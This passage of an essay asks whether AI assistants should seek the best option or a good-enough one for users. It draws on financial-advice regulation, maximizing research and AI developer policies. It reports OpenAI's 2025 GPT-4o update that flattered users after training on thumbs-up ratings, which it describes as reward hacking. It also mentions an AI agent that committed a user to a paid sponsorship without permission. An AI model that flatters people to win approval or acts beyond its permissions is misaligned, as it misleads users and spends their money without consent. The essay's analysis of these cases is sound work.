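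The proposal would have let a system maximize returns for the customer, and it set no minimum for the quality of the system's advice. It would have stopped the brokerage from programming its assistant to prefer the fee-paying fund among the ten equally safe bond funds. Other rules would have been needed to stop the assistant from choosing the leveraged fund based on a score that left out bad years.

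The SEC argued that software can spread a conflict to many investors quickly, and that investors may not understand a disclosure about a complicated model. Critics replied that the definition was broad enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet, and that firms might give up useful tools to avoid the work of checking them. The complaint about the definition was fair, but narrower wording could have met it. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said that any future attempt would need a new proposal.

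Regulation Best Interest still covers an assistant that recommends a fund to a retail customer. The proposed rule would also have covered designs that influence people without recommending anything. For example, a trading app might learn which customers trade more after seeing a burst of confetti, and show it to them because the firm earns money on each trade.

### What "best" adds

The rules and proposals combine two requirements, one for quality and one for loyalty.

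| Rule or proposal | Required quality | Conflicts of interest | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian best-interests duty | Careful preparation and appropriate advice | Client comes first | In force, with one of seven steps due to go |
| Levy's good advice duty | Fit for purpose and good | No separate test | Rejected in 2023 |
| Levy's fiduciary duty | Best available product, in the adviser's honest view | None without informed consent | Not adopted |
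| British targeted support | Suitable for the group and better than no support | Commissions generally banned | In force since April 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Acceptable risk, reduced as far as technically feasible | Not covered | Political agreement on a delay in May 2026 |
| British Automated Vehicles Act | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Not covered | Full system planned for 2027 |
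| Colorado's 2024 act | Reasonable care against discrimination | Not covered | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 act | No set level, but notices and explanations | Not covered | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SEC proposal on predictive analytics | No set level | Eliminate or neutralize | Withdrawn in 2025 |

In this small group, regulators use "best" only for people who advise others, and mainly to limit conflicts of interest. The Australian duty requires advisers to search carefully and put the client's interests first, but it doesn't clearly require them to recommend the best product. The US broker rule is similar. This makes practical sense because a regulator can often show that an adviser earned a commission but would struggle to prove which of several sound funds was best.

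Levy's fiduciary duty is the clearest exception, because it would have required the best product as well as loyalty. She thought requiring the best product was reasonable only for professionals whose clients pay them to look for it. The EU's requirement to reduce risk as far as technically feasible is a partial exception. It makes developers reduce risk below a merely acceptable level, but it concerns harm, and Article 9 does not require the system to give users the best possible service.

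Where regulators set lower standards for quality, they also tend to set stricter rules on pay. Britain lets firms make suggestions for whole groups but generally bans commissions on them, and Australia plans to do much the same for its less-trained advisers. The general AI laws set a level of risk or require notices, but don't address whether the system favours the company that runs it. Existing financial rules cover much of this for an AI financial adviser, but there is often no equivalent rule for an AI system that books travel or chooses a contractor. Its users may have to rely on general consumer law and whatever the company has promised them.

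## Which standard do users want?

People who settle for good enough in their own choices may still want an AI assistant to find the best option, because the assistant does the searching. For more than two decades, psychologists have studied how people choose for themselves, but their findings don't show what people want from someone who chooses for them. Users' ratings of an assistant's answers don't reliably show this either. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that users had liked in tests.

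### People who want the best

Simon argued that people satisfice because they can't do otherwise. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, proposed that people also differ in what they aim for. They called anyone who tries to find the best option a maximizer, even if that person fails.

In seven samples, 1,747 people rated their agreement with 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. They included students, nurses, people at a train station and potential jurors. One statement was "I never settle for second best". Others described habits, such as checking other radio stations while listening to something tolerable. The average score was 3.88, close to the middle of the scale, so "maximizer" and "satisficer" describe the ends of a range more than two kinds of people.

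Higher maximizing scores went with more regret (a correlation of 0.52), more depression (0.34) and less happiness (−0.25). Maximizing statistically accounts for only about 6% of the differences in happiness. Most of the link with happiness disappeared when the researchers controlled for regret, which fits their explanation. A maximizer can't be sure of having the best option without checking all the others, so every unchecked option is a reason for doubt, while a satisficer can ignore them. Maximizers also compared themselves with other people more, perhaps because it is hard to know whether you have the best option without seeing what others chose.

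These correlations don't show that maximizing makes people unhappy, since unhappy people may search more. But some experimental evidence suggests that maximizing does harm. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (Cheek and Schwartz, 2016) describes studies by Ma and Roese in which putting people into a maximizing frame of mind increased their regret and made them more likely to return or switch what they had chosen.

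### Better jobs, less satisfaction

Maximizers may gain something from their effort. *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) followed students from 11 colleges and universities as they looked for jobs in their final year. The table divides the students at the median maximizing score.

| | Maximizers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs they expected to apply for (median, outside the 15 top-ranked universities) | 20 | 10 |
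| Starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the job they accepted (1 to 9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Wish that they had pursued more options (1 to 9) | 5.09 | 4.52 |
| Negative feelings early in the search (1 to 9) | 5.54 | 4.81 |

The maximizers earned 20% more and were less satisfied. But the salary analysis included only about 125 of the 548 students who began the study. After the researchers controlled for sex, age, subject, grades and university rank, each extra point on the maximizing scale went with $2,630 more in salary. The two halves of the sample probably differed by less than two points on average, so these background factors seem to explain much of the $7,430 gap. The students also rated their jobs before starting them, so the ratings measure how they felt about the offer and not how the work turned out.

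A later study, *Maximizing as a predictor of job satisfaction and performance* (Giacopelli, Simpson and colleagues, 2013), did not find the same advantage. Among 237 full-time US workers, income had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on the original scale. The workers were 34 years old on average and reported their total income, which depends on much more than how they once looked for a job, so this wasn't a direct replication. The result is still a reason not to rely on the 20% figure.

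The lower satisfaction depends on how researchers measure maximizing, and by 2016 Cheek and Schwartz had counted 11 published measures. Giacopelli and colleagues found that maximizers were slightly less satisfied with their jobs on the original scale (−0.16), but slightly more satisfied on a rival scale that puts more weight on high standards (0.20). Some statements on the original scale, such as one about struggling to choose a video, describe difficulty in deciding more than a wish for the best. Other researchers separated these elements in data from more than 5,000 people and found that high standards had no relation to happiness, depression or life satisfaction. Unhappiness was associated with searching through alternatives and finding decisions hard.

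Schwartz helped create the original scale, but he and Cheek now exclude difficulty and regret from the definition of maximizing. They treat it as a goal (choosing the best) that a person pursues through a strategy (searching through alternatives). The measurement problem remains, and *Maximizing and Satisficing in Job Search* (2026) introduced another scale, developed with 1,052 people, for job seekers alone.

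### When someone else does the searching

An assistant can take over the choice of strategy while the user still sets the goal. Suppose the home buyer is choosing among equally safe bond funds, with returns spread evenly between 3.5% and 4.5%, and needs 20 minutes to read about each one.

| Funds compared | Average return of the best one | Yearly return on $60,000 | Time if she reads them herself |
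|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | $2,400 | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 4.25% | $2,550 | 1 hour |
| 9 | 4.40% | $2,640 | 3 hours |
| 99 | 4.49% | $2,694 | 33 hours |

A user comparing funds might sensibly stop after three, since the next six would take two hours and earn her only $90 more a year. An assistant can compare 99 funds in seconds and earn her $144 a year more than her own search would. If she satisfices to save effort, she has no reason to want the assistant to stop where she would have.

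Schwartz and colleagues' description of satisficers supports this. Their satisficer doesn't look for something better after making a choice, but will switch if something better turns up. A person like that should be happy to take the 99th fund from an assistant that found it. However, this description of the type isn't a finding about how people treat assistants.

The search also burdens the user, who has to explain what matters to her, check the result and live with any mistakes. If one projection in 50 contains an error large enough to put a fund at the top of the list, the chance that such an error determines the top fund is about 6% among three funds and 86% among 99. A user who says she wants the best fund is unlikely to want one that ranks first because of an error.

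Users may also want thorough searching without wanting bold action. One person might complain that an assistant stopped after comparing three funds, and another that it opened an account without asking. An assistant that compared every fund on the market and then waited for permission could satisfy both. The man whose AI agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos objected to the bill, not to the agent's effort. One anecdote can't show how common such complaints are, but it suggests that a survey asking whether people want AI agents to "do more" would mix up two questions: how thoroughly agents should search, and how much they should do without permission.

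It is harder to guess what committed maximizers would want. An assistant could spare them the search, which seems to be a large part of what makes maximizing unpleasant, but they would also miss the experience of having looked. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2022), in *The wellbeing implications of maximizing*, combined 108 papers covering 47,245 people and found that maximizers' lower wellbeing was less pronounced when they could focus on the process of choosing instead of the outcome. If that applies to delegation, a bare recommendation may suit maximizers badly, and they may want to see the options the assistant rejected. The graduates' behaviour weakly supports this. Those who maximized relied somewhat more on career services, rankings, family and comparisons with their peers, but they still made the decision themselves.

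If an assistant learns that someone wants the best when shopping, it might reasonably guess the same about their travel plans. *Maximizing Without Borders* (Kokkoris, 2019) reports two studies, the second a pre-registered replication, in which people who generally maximize also tended to do so across consumer goods, services and major life decisions. This is evidence only about how people choose for themselves. Someone who compares 40 hotels may do it because they enjoy it, and might hate to hand the task to an assistant.

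### Liked at once, rejected later

Companies that run AI assistants have a more direct source of evidence, because they can see which answers users approve of. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model flattered users excessively and supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

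According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those already used in training. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

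OpenAI released the update after automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery and chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

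This is reward hacking with user approval as the proxy objective. It is weaker evidence that individual users changed their minds, because the people who complained may not have been the people who gave good ratings in the test, and many users may have gone on liking the flattery. OpenAI also changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment, so its account doesn't show how much harm the thumbs-up signal did alone. The episode concerned the tone and judgement of the answers, so it doesn't show whether users want an assistant to search longer or stop sooner.

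It does give a good reason to distinguish what people rate highly at once from what they endorse later. The home buyer might give a thumbs-up to a cheerful message about a fund that returns 12% and be indifferent to one about a money-market fund. Three years later, after a bad year, she would reverse both judgments.

A later rating can also be misleading. If no bad year comes, she will be delighted with the leveraged fund, and her rating will reward the assistant for luck. Jurors make a similar mistake when they judge care by its results. A later rating is more useful if she first learns what could have happened and what the assistant knew when it recommended the fund.

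Measuring long-term satisfaction can also penalize good results. The graduates who maximized had higher salaries but liked their jobs less, partly because they kept thinking about the jobs they hadn't taken. An assistant trained to leave people satisfied could learn to prevent such regret by never mentioning the alternatives. Its users might well be happier, but they couldn't tell when it had found them a poor deal. A developer who measures how people feel about a result therefore needs to measure the result too.

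### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published specification for its models, comes closest to a standard of full effort on the user's behalf, within limits on the means a model may use.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the service that does the user no good. Here, "optimize" mainly specifies whose benefit counts, rather than requiring the best possible response. Regulators use "best interest" in much the same way. The commitment doesn't specify how much better an answer must be to justify another hour of searching.

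The limits are easier to recognize. OpenAI expects a model that acts for someone to fill gaps in its instructions while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists ways to make the model's errors less harmful, including staying within bounds, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. If an assistant following this advice knew that its projections left out bad years, it would tell the home buyer.

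According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the document added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". This matters for effort because users can't tell from a recommendation how thoroughly the model searched. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reports a larger revision on 29 October 2026, which reorganized the guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also clarified the guidance on side effects. Faithfulness to intent is a sensible aim when OpenAI doesn't know whether a given user wants the best result or one that is good enough, but the model still has to work out which.

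These documents record how a company wants its models to behave, but the models may not behave that way. For example, the Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The documents are also poor evidence of what users want, since OpenAI has its own reasons to limit side effects, including its reputation and legal risk. In 2025, the company conceded that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users and promised them more control over how ChatGPT behaves. Separate settings for effort and permission to act would fit that promise, though users would have to know what they wanted before choosing.

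### An experiment on delegation

Researchers could test this by giving people real money to spend through an assistant on something they need, such as a phone plan or a flight. They would assign each person at random to one of three assistants:

- One takes the first option that meets the person's requirements.
- One compares every option on a vetted list and takes the best.
- One looks for the best deal by any lawful means, including bargaining with sellers.

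Half of each assistant's users would see the rejected options, and the rest would see only the result. Before starting, everyone would say which assistant they would prefer. They would also complete separate measures of high standards, searching and difficulty in deciding, because the total score from the original 13 statements would blur the differences that matter most here.

Participants would rate the assistant immediately and again a month later. They would then see what each of the three assistants would have bought, the price, and the actions it would have taken, and choose one to make their next purchase. That choice would be the best evidence of what they endorse, because they would make it with full information and spend their own money. The researchers would also need to record the quality of each purchase and any action that went beyond the instructions, so that they didn't have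 to rely on satisfaction ratings.

The study would need about 140 people in each of the six groups, or 840 in all, to detect a difference in satisfaction as large as the one between the two halves of the graduates. It would need several times as many to find out whether maximizers and satisficers want different assistants.

The people who initially asked for the first acceptable option would be the most informative. If most of them switched to the vetted list after seeing what they had missed, they had been satisficing to save effort, and a designer could give them a more thorough search without going against their wishes. If they kept the assistant that stopped early, even though they could have had a better result without giving anything up, they would be the kind of satisficers that philosophers have found hard to defend. And if people liked the bargaining assistant's prices but rejected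 it after reading the messages it had sent to sellers, designers would know to limit its actions but not its search.
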